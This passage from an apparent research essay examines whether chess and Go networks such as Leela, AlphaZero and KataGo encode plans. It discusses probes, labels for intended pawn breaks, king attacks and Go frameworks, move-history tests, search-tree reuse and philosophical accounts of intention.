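In a hypothetical example, if named features predict White's plan with 70% accuracy, the best possible accuracy from the complete position is 80%, and the probe reaches 76%, then the probe covers 60% of the gap between 70% and 80%. The best possible accuracy is below 100% because the position does not contain Black's future replies. For chess, a researcher could only estimate it by training a strong predictor on complete positions. An estimate that is too low would overstate how much of the gap the probe covers.

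A probe's score can also fall because the data have become less informative, even if the network still uses them about as well. This happened in Garg's own small transformers, where a change in the data lowered one probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40 and the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47, while the share covered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. Likewise, a plan probe might score lower at move 25 than at move 12 only because White's later moves depend more on Black's, so each stage of the game needs its own measured floor and ceiling.

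### Comparing the signal with the pawn structure over time

To test persistence directly, the researcher runs a trained probe at each of White's turns in games outside its training set. Among the positions where the probe's signal is on, the researcher counts how often the signal is still on 12 plies later and how often the pawn structure is still the same. If the two rates are equal, the signal's persistence is not evidence of a plan.

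Even if they differ, it is more informative to separate the games by whether the pawns changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signal is on at move 12 in 1,000 games and still on 12 plies later in 660. In the 600 games where the pawns had not changed, the signal survived in 540 (90%), but in the other 400 it survived in only 120 (30%). The signal mostly followed the pawns, so the overall survival rate of 66% is weak evidence of a lasting plan. If the signal had survived in 340 of the 400 games where the pawns changed (85%), the pawn structure could not have been the main reason it lasted.

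The researcher first has to separate the pawn changes that should end the plan from those that should not. When Black's ...b5 blocks White's b-pawn, a good plan signal should switch off. When Black plays ...a5 and the players exchange pawns on b4, the structure changes but White can still be aiming for b5, so the signal should stay on.

In the reverse case, the plan changes while the pawns stay put, as in Botvinnik's game against Keres, where White moved a rook to b1 and then switched to the center. The signal should change in the position where the network chooses the first central move. If it changes only after that move is played, it may just be detecting the move. The same checks apply to other features that change slowly, such as castled kings and missing pieces.

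### Reaching the same position by different moves

Another test reaches the same position through two different sequences of moves, so the current board can't explain any difference between the network's activations in the two cases. The test requires a network that receives more than the current position. *UniMaia* (2026) describes Leela's input as 112 planes. The eight most recent positions take up 104 of them, and the rest cover such things as castling rights and the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move. The test can't work on the retrained Leela that Jenner and colleagues made and Cruz also used, because that network receives only the current board.

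For an example, let the Carlsbad game continue 6...Be7 7.Bd3 O-O 8.Qc2 Nbd7 9.Nge2 Re8 10.O-O Nf8. Then compare:

- **Order A:** 11.f3 Be6 12.Rab1 Rc8
- **Order B:** 11.Rab1 Be6 12.f3 Rc8

Both move orders lead to the same position with White to move. White's latest move prepared b4 in order A and e4 in order B. If the network carries an aim over from its latest move, b4 should be more likely after order A and e4 after order B.

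The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the network the same current board with each history. Set the count of plies since the last pawn move to the same value, because it would otherwise be 3 in order A and 1 in order B.
2. Compare the plan signal and the probabilities of b4 and e4.
3. Repeat with pairs of moves that serve no particular plan, such as h3 and Kh1, to learn how much any change of history shifts the results.
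4. Let the network play on against the same replies. Only two of the seven earlier boards differ between A and B, and both drop out of the input after six more plies. A difference that lasts longer must come from the moves played in the meantime.

The closest thing to this test is an informal one in *How Leela uses history planes*, a discussion on the project's mailing list (Cooke, 2018). Cooke looked at a position where Black could win White's queen with a bishop move to b4. Black's knight had just moved to c6, where it protected b4. Leela gave the bishop move a probability of 19.3% with the history and 0.31% without it. When Black's previous move did not protect b4, the probability was tiny either way. Cooke suggested that Leela uses the history to find squares that have recently gained support. Another participant, Chris Whittington, thought Leela might extract something like a plan of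 action from a sequence of moves, but these results show only that it uses the history as a clue to a tactic.

Someone else in the discussion objected that Leela had always trained with the history, so removing it produces an unfamiliar input and an unfair comparison. Jenner and colleagues also tried artificial substitutes, such as zeros or repeated copies of the current board. Orders A and B avoid the objection because both histories are real. It is unclear how far back Leela uses the history. *cccc leela komodo event for 3rd place* (2018), a post on the Leela Chess Zero blog, states that one or two plies of history give about as meaningful a result as the full game. That would be more consistent with the history supplying short-range clues than plans, though newer networks may differ.

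Go suits this test well because players can often build the same framework by playing the moves in many different orders. KataGo, an open-source Go program, has a setting that makes it ignore the moves before the position it is searching. According to its example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, the setting keeps bad earlier moves from influencing KataGo's choices, and is on by default for analysis and off for play.

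A positive result would still have two explanations. David Wu, who created KataGo, describes one of them in a passage quoted in Hoffmann's forum thread *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*. In his example, a hallway has a lever at each end, one good and one bad, and only the search can tell which is which. If the search chose to walk left on the previous turn, the left lever is probably the good one, so the network should learn to treat that move as evidence and continue left. The network could likewise prefer b4 after order A because the earlier moves are evidence that b4 is best, without any commitment to the minority attack.

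One could separate the two explanations by training another network on games whose early moves were chosen at random from sensible options. The history would then contain no evidence of what a strong search preferred. If the difference between A and B disappeared, Wu's explanation would be more likely. With networks that keep an internal state between moves, such as the Sokoban agents in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a researcher could also change the state without changing the input.

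### Playing many continuations from one position

A different test, which works even for a memoryless network, measures when a plan becomes settled. The network plays on from one position many times, sampling each of White's moves from its move probabilities. Black replies by a fixed rule at first, so that the variation comes only from White. A chess player or a program then labels each continuation with the plan White followed.

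The researcher has to add the randomness. Sandmann and colleagues explain that Leela samples its moves in training games, with less randomness after the opening, but plays the move its search visited most in real games. Too much randomness would spoil the test, because White would blunder and have to abandon its plans.

Let a be White's first move, g the plan White goes on to follow and x the starting position. The first move's share in deciding the plan is

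I(a; g | x) = H(g | x) − H(g | a, x)

where H is the uncertainty in bits. In the three invented positions below, White starts with Rab1 half the time and f3 half the time, and every continuation is either a minority attack or a central break.

| | Minority attack after Rab1 | Minority attack after f3 | Uncertainty about the plan | Part removed by the first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 95% | 95% | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |
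| Position 2 | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Position 3 | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In position 1 the plan is nearly settled before White moves. In position 2 it arises largely from a random choice between two first moves, and in position 3 from something later. This limits what a probe can predict, as it did with the two continuations that reached b5 at different plies. In positions 2 and 3, no probe on the starting activations could predict the plan of a particular continuation with more than 50% accuracy. A perfect probe would assign both plans equal probability.

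The network could already have a plan only in Position 1, and even there it might not have one. The minority attack might simply be by far the best option, in which case named features would probably predict it too.

In position 2, the board stores White's choice. Once the rook is on b1, b4 becomes more attractive, and the network is likely to play it next. A memoryless network has no record of whether it moved the rook there itself, so it would continue in exactly the same way if another player had.

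This only keeps the play consistent if each step makes the next one more attractive. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where it doesn't. Its chess transformers see only the current position and sort each move's estimated chance of winning into one of 128 bins. In an overwhelmingly winning position, several moves can fall into the top bin, and the program then "plays somewhat randomly rather than committing to a plan". In one game it had a checkmate in three moves but played the first move of a checkmate in five. Nothing guaranteed that it would continue with that checkmate, and it could alternate between ways of winning until it drew or even lost. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let the chess engine Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all had scores above 99%.

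### Does recomputing an aim count as having a plan?

Suppose a network with no memory works out the minority attack from scratch on every move and carries it through despite all resistance. Whether it had a plan depends on how we define a plan.

On one view, a plan requires commitment. Bratman (1987), a philosopher of action, treats intentions as parts of incomplete plans, which guide later reasoning and help people organize their activities over time. *Two Faces of Intention* also rejects the idea that an intention is just a combination of desires and beliefs. People often decide in advance what they will do, and the decision then has an influence of its own. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* adds that prior intentions resist reconsideration. Because people have limited time and attention and need to coordinate, they often leave a decision alone out of habit, without deliberating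 about whether to reopen it.

A memoryless network cannot meet this requirement because it stores no earlier decision that it could keep without reconsidering. When it seems to follow a plan, it is repeating the same calculation at each move and getting the same answer.

On the other view, a plan is a disposition, or a reliable tendency to choose moves that serve the same aim across many circumstances. In a well-known example, the designer of one chess program complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The rival's code contained no such rule, but the description was useful because it predicted the play. Opponents could count on the queen coming out and could chase it around the board. Similarly, "White is playing the minority attack" could be true of a network that stores no such decision, as long as the description predicts the network's moves.

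The dispositional view risks attributing plans to too many networks. If b4 and b5 are simply the strongest moves, a tendency to play strong moves already predicts them, and the supposed plan explains nothing more. A better test uses positions where two moves are about equally good but only one serves the aim. If the network regularly picks that one, the aim helps to predict its play. Ruoss and colleagues' transformers would fail this test because they chose almost at random between winning moves.

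The two sides would therefore look for different evidence. Someone who holds the dispositional view would accept consistent play across many sampled continuations, including those where Black disrupts the attack, as long as neither move strength nor named board features explain it. Someone who requires commitment would want the network's choice to depend on how it reached the position. The most convincing result would be a network that stays with b4 after preparing it, even when e4 becomes slightly better, but switches to e4 if it reached the same position another way.

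An agent can be committed to a plan and still drop it later. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, define commitment by the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. For example, White could be allowed to give up the minority attack if Black blocks the b-pawn, but not merely because Black attacks a bishop. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, goes further and argues that good planning also includes dropping some plans without reconsidering them. So even under Cohen and Levesque's stricter definition, a sudden change to the central break would not show that White never planned the minority attack.

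The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what researchers should look for. They can only look for a disposition in a network without history planes, whereas commitment is possible in a network that has them, though only over the few moves that the input covers.

### When the search carries its work over to the next move

A complete program can have a memory even if its network has none. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, kept part of its search tree after each move. A passage in the forum thread *Google's AlphaGo team has been working on chess* describes how the program made the resulting position its new starting point, kept everything it had found beyond that position, and discarded the rest. KataGo does the same. Its settings file gives the example of a search that examined 200 positions on one turn, 50 of which were still relevant after the opponent's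 reply. With a limit of 200, KataGo then needs to examine only 150 new ones.

Tries carried over from an earlier search can favor a plan that the program has already explored. Suppose the search inherits 50 tries, 40 for a move that continues the minority attack and 10 for a central move. It makes 150 more tries, then plays the move with the highest total. The central move needs at least 91 of the new tries, or 61%, to be chosen. If the search had started with an empty tree and made 150 tries, the central move would have needed only 76, or 51%.

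The search formula weakens this advantage by giving a bonus to moves with few tries, so the central move tends to catch up. With enough new tries, the inherited ones hardly matter. But programs often stop early. According to Sandmann and colleagues, Leela ends its search once no other move can overtake the one with the most tries. If inherited tries count towards that lead, the program will spend less time on alternatives to a line it already favors. This resembles the habit of not reconsidering that Bratman describes, and it has a similar cause, since thinking takes time.

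An experiment could test how closely reusing the search tree between moves resembles commitment to a plan. *mctx-az*, a modified version of a Google DeepMind search library, lets a researcher either pass the old tree on to the next search or clear it. The researcher could play the same positions both ways, with the same total number of simulations per move, and count how often White changes plans. If White kept to its plans longer with the old tree, the extra persistence would come from the search. To study the network's own contribution, a researcher would have to clear the tree before every move or not use search at all.

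## A plan as an intended target in chess: pawn breaks and king attacks

Under the first definition, a network has a plan if its activations encode a target that it will pursue over later moves. The target could be the enemy king or the b5 break in a Carlsbad position. The number, order and timing of the moves can vary.

Testing this requires positions labelled with the network's targets, but game databases do not contain such labels. Most probing studies instead use labels for features of the current position. Of the neural-network studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi surveyed, twice as many address position assessment as planning.

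### Possible, good and intended breaks

A label for b5 could mean several things. The break is possible if White can get a pawn to b5 within N plies without losing material. It is good if going for it gives White about as high an expected result as anything else. It is intended if the network chooses moves that bring it about. These invented cases show how the labels can disagree:

| Carlsbad position | Possible | Good | Intended |
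|---|---|---|---|
| White could play b5, but Black's attack on the other side would be faster | Yes | No | No |
| b5 and e4 are equally strong, and the network always prepares e4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The network prepares b5 although e4 is much stronger | Yes | No | Yes |
| The network prepares b5 and overlooks that Black can block it | No | No | Yes |

In most positions the labels agree, because a strong network usually aims for breaks that work. In those positions, a probe that has learned "b5 is good here" gives the same answers as one that has learned "the network is aiming for b5". Researchers can only tell the two apart using positions where the labels disagree, which they have to collect deliberately.

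A strong engine can determine whether the break is possible by searching for a safe way to reach b5. To find out whether the break is good, the researcher can have the engine play two sets of games, one in which White must play b5 within N plies and one in which White is forbidden to, and compare White's average scores.

The label for "intended" has to come from the network's own play. From a position x, the network plays both sides K times with sampled moves, and the researcher records

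q(x) = (games in which a white pawn reaches b5 within N plies) / K

With K = 100, the standard error of q is at most 5 percentage points. The probe can learn to predict q instead of a yes-or-no label.

The network's training games are a poor substitute. In the self-play that McGrath and colleagues describe, AlphaZero sampled its moves only for the first 30 plies and then always played the move its search had tried most. A typical Carlsbad position arises after about 20 plies, so in a 20-ply window starting there, only the first half would contain sampled moves. In 80% of the games, a side resigned once its expected score fell to 5%, and a game that ends early can't show whether White would have played b5. The moves also came from the full program, including search, so these games would not show what the policy network does on its own.

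The window needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Cruz suggests that Leela looks ahead about seven plies at most. If b5 usually comes within that range, ordinary look-ahead could explain a successful probe, so positions where the break mostly comes later make a better test.

### Three ways to mislabel a break

q can be high even if the network was not aiming for b5. Suppose Black makes a mistake at ply 12 that lets White win a piece with b5 at ply 13. A label based on that game would count White as aiming for b5 from the start, although the opportunity arose only at ply 12. Playing many games helps, because Black won't make the same mistake every time, but if such opportunities are common, q will still be high.

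The researcher can therefore also look for preparation. In the first few plies, the network should prefer moves that make b5 easier over equally strong moves that do not. To measure "easier" independently of the network's own aims, the researcher can have a different program take over after each move. If that program reaches b5 in 50% of games after Rab1 and in 20% after h3, then Rab1 counts as preparation.

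The opposite error occurs when the opponent prevents the break. If White plays Rab1 and b4 but Black blocks with ...b5 in time, the label is negative even though White had the target. A good opponent will do this most often against the most dangerous attacks, so these errors will be most common in the positions where White's aim is clearest.

One remedy is a second set of games in which Black plays sound moves but does not react on the queenside. If the network plays b5 in 25% of games against the ordinary Black and in 85% of these games, b5 was probably part of the network's plan, and the ordinary Black was preventing it. Figures of 20% and 25% would give little sign of a prevented plan. The comparison is imperfect because an undefended queenside also makes b5 a better move, and the network might play it only for that reason.

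A label can also end up describing the pawn structure. Suppose half the positions in a dataset have the Carlsbad structure, and b5 follows in 60% of those and 5% of the rest. A probe that detects only the structure, answering "yes" when it is present and "no" otherwise, will be right 77.5% of the time (the average of 60% and 95%). Among the Carlsbad positions alone, it will be right 60% of the time, the same as always answering "yes".

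### Labelling a king attack

A king attack can't be identified by checking a single square. Banaee and Lowry (2026), in *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, propose a label based on several moves of play. They describe each position by seven measurements, including material, mobility and pressure on enemy pieces, and define a strategy as a region in the space of these measurements. They recognize a "King Attack" when a game stays in that strategy's region for consecutive moves while heading towards its center. In Tal against Hecht (1962), White's play met this condition for three moves after move 15, and expert commentary describes an attack at that stage.

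The pressure measurement adds up attacks on all enemy pieces, so this label doesn't identify the king as the target. A minority attack with several white pieces aimed at the queenside could also raise the pressure. Banaee and Lowry set the regions' boundaries by hand and demonstrated the method on two master games. They also seem inconsistent about whether a king attack requires the attacker's own vulnerability to be low or high. The method detects an attack that is already under way, so to mark an intended attack, the label would have to go on positions several moves earlier.

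A narrower measurement might work better, such as the number of squares around the enemy king that a side attacks, which is one of McGrath and colleagues' concepts. A researcher could define an attack as a rise of at least two in this number within 20 plies that lasts for three of White's turns. They could then compare the results with the judgment of strong players and adjust the thresholds.

A probe for king attacks could also learn to detect attacks only around g8 and miss them when Black has castled queenside. McGrath and colleagues describe a similar problem with a sparse probe for "can capture the queen", which might give weight only to the squares where queens are most often vulnerable and miss captures elsewhere. In a network with one token per square, the king-attack probe could instead read the activations on whichever square the king occupies.

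### Most probes have targeted the present board

McGrath and colleagues set the pattern for later work with their 2021 study of AlphaZero. They define a concept as a function of the network's input, so nearly all of their 209 concepts describe the current board. They programmed 116 of these themselves and took the other 93 from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function. Its king safety score, for example, depends on the pieces that attack squares around the king and on the pawns that shelter it.

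The positions came from 100,000 human games. For concepts with a numerical value, McGrath and colleagues report r², which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. Probes for Stockfish's total score reached an r² above 0.75 after 10 layers, once the network had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. The concepts that the probes predicted poorly were disproportionately about pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that their use of sparse probes may partly explain this, because a board usually has more pawns than other pieces. A sparse probe's failure to find an intended pawn break would therefore be only weak evidence that the network has none.

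Two kinds of label in the study concern later moves. The first is whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn. Probe accuracy for this label rose throughout the network, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead. The second is whether the next move in the human game was a capture on a given square. They chose eight squares, including b5. This kind of label is the only one in the study that depends on what a player went on to do. To label an intended target, it would have to cover more than the next move, and the moves would have to come from AlphaZero's own games, since a human's capture on b5 is weak evidence of what AlphaZero would have played.

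Features found without labels have a similarly short range. In the table by Lin and colleagues, the king-threat feature with the longest range marks squares where an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves.

AlphaZero became better at king attacks as it trained. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the AlphaZero study, looked at 100 games between the versions at 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. He thought the later version was much better at recognizing which attacks would succeed. But his judgment is about the games, so it can't show whether the network represented an attack in advance.

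### A network can understand attacks without using the human definition

King safety also appears in Stockfish, which has used a neural network to evaluate positions since version 12. The network could represent that an attack is promising, but because a separate search chooses the moves, they would not show whether the network has a plan to attack.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, took 100,000 positions and trained linear probes on the network's input and on its first hidden layer. All the hand-written concepts, which again describe the present board, were easier to read from the hidden layer than from the input. Accuracy more than quadrupled for "winnable", which lowers the score of endgames known to be hard to win, but barely changed for "space", which counts safe central squares.

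King safety was hard to detect in the network. It accounted for 8.6% of the variation in Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation but only 1.9% in the network's. But when Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage, the network evaluated attacks more realistically and seemed better at assessing threats that might take several moves to carry out. They conclude that the network has learned its own, more effective way to evaluate king safety.

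This inspection was informal, but it shows a risk for any probe of plans. If a probe for "White is preparing a king attack" fails, the network may lack such a target, or it may represent one that doesn't match the researcher's definition. Labels based on the network's own play reduce this risk but don't remove it, because someone still has to decide which moves count as an attack.

### Probe accuracy and a concept's importance

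A probe can also detect a concept that matters little to the network. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured the importance of six concepts by removing them from the training data. To remove the bishop pair, for instance, they discarded every position in which only one side had two bishops. They trained a new Stockfish network on the remaining positions and had it play 9,000 games against the normal one.

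| Advantage or feature removed from training | Rating points lost |
|---|---|
| Queen | 31.6 |
| Bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Rook pair | 11.7 |
| Knight pair | 10.0 |
| Bishops on opposite colors | 6.7 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair about equally well in the normal network, although losing the bishop pair lowered the rating by twice as many points. Across the six concepts, a linear probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the rating loss. The drop in accuracy when the network had trained without the concept correlated more strongly with the rating loss, at 0.83 for the linear probe and 0.92 for a small neural network used as a probe. Six concepts are few for such a comparison, and all of them describe the pieces on the current board.

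The method would be hard to apply to the minority attack. Pálsson and Björnsson never had to discard more than 14% of their data, and they chose concepts that appear and disappear during a game. If a researcher removed every game with a minority attack, the new network would train on far fewer Carlsbad positions of any kind. It might then play the structure badly for reasons unrelated to that plan.

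### Strategic themes that fade in later layers

The labels closest to plans come from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 chess positions that experts sorted by strategic theme. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, published in October 2025, uses six of its themes to probe the 270-million-parameter transformer. One of the six, "Advancement of a/b/c Pawns", would cover the minority attack, and another, "Advancement of f/g/h Pawns", would cover a pawn storm against a castled king.

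These two themes concern future play, but they reflect what experts think should be played, so they are labels for "good" in the sense used above. The study did not check whether the network went on to advance the pawns. Other themes, such as knight outposts and open files, are closer to descriptions of the present board.

The most accurate method looked for a direction v in the activations, with few nonzero weights, along which positions with the theme score higher than positions without it:

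v · h(with theme) > v · h(without theme)

It reached 83% accuracy for the a-, b- and c-pawns and 85% for the f-, g- and h-pawns. The study compared layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18. Accuracy was around 80–85% for well-defined themes in the early layers but typically 50–65% by layer 15. The study interprets this drop as a drift from human concepts towards "alien representations".

The numbers don't fully support that interpretation. The network might use a theme in its early layers and then discard it, as AlphaZero may do with threats, which McGrath and colleagues' probes read best from an early layer. The network might also keep the theme in a form that a linear probe can't read. For example, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then restore it. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at telling whether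 White had a queen, even though the network was restoring the board almost perfectly.

The 2025 study also tested a small neural network as a probe, and its accuracy fell with depth too. But this probe was less accurate overall than the linear methods (63% for the a-, b- and c-pawns), so it may have had too few training examples.

High accuracy in the early layers isn't good evidence of a plan either. At layer 2 the network has done little processing, and the study reports no probe on the raw board for comparison. The probe could also succeed by detecting the move being considered. This transformer receives a candidate move along with the position, and the study recorded the activations for the network's preferred move. In a position that calls for advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn, that move may well be such an advance.

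The study's most useful idea for testing plans is to try the probes on Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, so memorized openings are of little use. With the most accurate method, probes trained on ordinary chess were 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate on 240 labelled Chess960 positions. For the a-, b- and c-pawns, accuracy fell from 83% to 77%. The study presents this drop as a sign of memorized patterns, though most of the accuracy remained. Directions found this way could also be used to steer the network.

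### A test with matched Carlsbad positions

None of these studies compared positions that have the same pawn structure but lead to different plans. Such a comparison could confirm the target definition, or count against it, as follows:

1. **Choose the positions.** Collect Carlsbad positions with identical pawns and the same pieces on each side, where both sides have castled and White is to move. Use the version of Leela that sees only the current board, so that a probe on the raw board has the same information to work with.
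2. **Label them by playing on.** Play 100 games from each position without search. Keep positions where b5 follows in at least 80% of games and positions where it follows in at most 20% and White usually plays e4 instead. The breaks should mostly come after the seventh ply.
3. **Form pairs.** Match each b5 position with an e4 position. Use positions where a strong engine rates the two breaks about equally, so that "b5 is good" cannot predict the choice.
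4. **Train two probes.** Give one the raw board and a list of named features, such as a rook on b1 or a knight on e2. Give the other the same information and the activations from one layer. Repeat this for every layer.
5. **Test on new games.** Put all positions from the same game on the same side of the split between training and test data.

The last step matters more for plans than for most concepts. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate positions and split the rest at random, so two neighboring positions from one game could end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set. If White pursues b5 for ten moves, those positions look alike and have the same label, so a probe could score well by recognizing the game.

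In the matched set, a probe that detects only the Carlsbad structure will be right 50% of the time. Suppose the probe given the board and named features is right 68% of the time, and adding the activations raises this to 80%. With 4,000 test positions from separate games, the standard error of each figure is about 0.7 points or less, so chance would not explain the 12-point gap.

Two matched positions must still differ somewhere, because this network always gives the same output for the same board. For example, White's knight might stand on f3 in one and on e2 in the other. A positive result would mean that the network has combined such differences into a signal for a target, and that the baseline probe could not do the same from the board and the named features. It would not show that the plan is independent of the board.

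The next check uses pawn structures that the probe has never seen. A probe for b5 alone can't transfer to a structure with a different break, so the probe should predict for every square whether a white pawn will advance there and challenge a black pawn within 20 plies. After training on Carlsbad positions, it could be tested on positions where White has an isolated pawn on d4 and the natural break is d5. A probe that had learned only to associate b5 with a black pawn on c6 would fail this test.

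The researcher should also check that the signal falls when the target becomes unreachable. For example, in a position where the players have exchanged a-pawns and White has a pawn on b4, the researcher could move Black's pawn from b7 to b5. White's b-pawn can then no longer advance, and no other white pawn can capture on b5. The researcher should use new games from the edited position to confirm that the break has become rare, and the signal for b5 should drop too. The signal should barely change after a similar-sized edit that doesn't affect the break, such as moving Black's h-pawn from h7 to h6.

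A probe on the raw board might also pass this check, since a black pawn on b5 is easy to detect. A harder version leaves b5 empty but moves a black piece so that White would lose material by playing b5 at any time in the foreseeable future, and the signal should fall there too. If the edit only delays the break, for example by making White play a3 first, the signal should stay high.

Passing all these checks would support the claim that the network encodes a target. To show that the network also uses the signal, researchers would need to change the signal and watch several of the moves that follow.

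The clearest evidence against the definition would be that the games show different targets in the matched positions, but neither a linear probe nor a small neural network predicts them better when given activations from any layer. The researcher would first need to show that the same methods can find something known to be in the network, such as the third-ply move in Leela's puzzles. Otherwise, the probes might have missed a target that the network does represent.

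A signal could also improve the predictions without representing a target. If it works only in Carlsbad positions, or stays high after b5 has become unreachable, it probably describes the pawn structure. It might instead track which break is stronger rather than which one the network will pursue. To test for this, the researcher would need positions outside the matched set where b5 is stronger but the network consistently plays for e4. If the signal still indicates b5 there, it is tracking the stronger break.

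## A plan as an intended region in Go and Hex

In Go, the target is often a region, which is harder to label than the b5 break. A framework may cover forty points, and White can profit from it without enclosing it. If Black invades, White can attack the invading stones and gain territory elsewhere while Black defends them. White may even trade the whole region for another.

Go players know this. In the forum thread *Sector lines and existing stones* (2022), one participant calls a moyo "just a framework that can go either way", towards territory or towards influence. Go Magic's *Go Strategy and Tactics* describes open formations early in the game as bases for large attacks. Another forum post, *Using moyos à la O*, recommends a move whose purpose becomes clear only after the opponent invades.

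A label for an intended region therefore can't just record whether White ends up owning it. Suppose the network plays 100 games from one position, as in the labelling method for b5. White keeps the region in 60 of them, and Black lives inside it in the other 40. If White wins by 5 points on average in the first group and by 4 in the second, White gave up only about a point by letting Black in, and those 40 games shouldn't count as failures. If White instead loses the second group by 10 points on average, those games probably were failures.

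The region also needs a defined boundary. GNU Go, an older program, used a hand-written rule to sort points into territory, moyo and area, where territory generally lies within moyo and moyo within area. Human players use these terms less precisely, and kvasir suspects in *Moyo by examples* that "moyo" often refers to smaller, tighter patterns than many Western players imagine.

### What KataGo's ownership output predicts

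KataGo's network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how it learns to do this from games against itself. Let p be the predicted probability that White will own a point. Let o be 1 if White did own it at the end, 0 if Black did, and 0.5 if they shared it. Training penalizes the prediction by

−o × ln p − (1 − o) × ln(1 − p)

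The output is 2p − 1, so it runs from −1 (certainly Black's) to +1 (certainly White's). A value of 0.4 means White should end up with the point in about 70% of games. On average, the penalty is lowest when p matches how often White gets the point in such positions. The penalty is the same whether White built the region on purpose or got it by accident.

Wu added this output to speed up learning. A loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network evaluated wrongly, but ownership does. Without the ownership and score predictions, the network needed about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength in short training runs. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo does not use the ownership output when it plays.

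The output works much like a linear probe built into the network. It takes a weighted sum of the final activations at a point and maps it to a value between −1 and +1. Like a probe, the output does not show that the network uses this information to choose moves, though the network could, since it computes the move probabilities from the same activations.

### A predicted owner may have no plan to build

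Wu posted some early ownership maps on a Go forum under the name lightvector, in the thread *Predicted ownership heatmaps* (2019). In one map, a corner held a single black stone, and a nearby point was marked as probably White's because the network predicted that White would approach the corner there. The map therefore reflects the moves the network predicts for both players, not only one player's aims.

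Some players called these maps "influence", which led to another thread, *KataGo does not show influence* (2019). Wu replied there that he had always called the output a prediction of ownership, and that this prediction might not agree with the network's separate predictions of the winner and the score.

These invented cases show how far predicted ownership and intention can differ:

| Region | Predicted white ownership | Does White intend to build there? |
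|---|---|---|
| A corner that White has already secured | 0.95 | No, it needs no more moves |
| An area that White will gain while chasing a weak group | 0.50 | No, the group is the target |
| An open side that White wants to develop and Black can still reduce | 0.20 | Yes |

Averaging ownership across games can hide a plan completely. White might build on the right in half of the games from a position and at the top in the other half, with Black taking whichever region White leaves. Both regions would then have a predicted ownership of 0, although White has a clear target in every game. A region whose owner depends on an unpredictable fight would also have a value of 0. KataGo's documentation describes an option to report how much the ownership predictions vary across the search, but the variation could be large in both cases.

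### Ownership maps in a 2026 study of Go

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) uses ownership maps to measure the "strategic tension" of a whole position, meaning how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another.

The method marks an empty point as contested if its ownership is between 0.05 and 0.75 in either player's favor. At the upper limit, the favored player has an 87.5% chance of owning the point. The method joins neighboring contested points into zones and splits a zone where the values differ too much. It then adds a stone at a random empty point for the player whose turn it is, and records how the ownership of each zone and each group of stones shifts. It repeats this with several random stones. Two groups, or a group and a zone, get a strong link if the same added stones shift both. The tension is the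 largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links. It is high when many parts of the board are strongly linked.

The zones let researchers draw a region reproducibly, although they have to choose the cutoffs. Cerioli and colleagues chose the lower cutoff to exclude neutral points, but they note that it can also exclude unsettled points. This could leave holes in a young framework, where many values are close to zero.

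Cerioli and colleagues' method could also help find trades. When an added stone shifts one area towards White and another towards Black, the two areas may be candidates for a trade. Cerioli and colleagues discard the direction of each shift when they calculate tension, but someone looking for trades could keep it.

High tension is not evidence of a plan. Beginners' games had more tension than random play, which Cerioli and colleagues attribute to crowded local fighting rather than strategy. Tension was also about the same whether the added stone was random or KataGo's preferred move. This suggests that tension describes the position but is a poor guide to what the player to move is trying to do.

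To check that the maps do not just reflect quirks of KataGo, they compared the maps with results from Leela Zero, another open-source Go program. Leela Zero has no ownership output, so they had it play each of 50 positions to the end 200 times and averaged the final ownership. On empty points, the correlation between the two programs was mostly between 0.70 and 0.98. The average difference was mainly between 0.15 and 0.35, or about 7 to 18 percentage points in the probability of owning a point. Random values would have differed by 0.67 on average.

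That is good evidence that the maps contain real information about who will own each area. But two programs can both predict that White will own the right side and still differ on whether White should play any moves there.

### Probing for the word "moyo"

The most direct attempt to find frameworks inside a Go network used players' comments as labels. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 10,000 games that volunteers had reviewed move by move. The 9,524 games on full-size boards contain 458,182 comments. For each of 30 common Go terms, they labelled each position by whether its comment contained the term.

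They then trained linear probes on two policy networks. One had learned to imitate 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, learned by playing against itself and is much stronger. The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random position with the term in its comment higher than a random position without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

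| Term | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone that approaches a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki (the opening) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Moyo | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Influence | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Invasion | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Territory | 0.63 | 0.66 |

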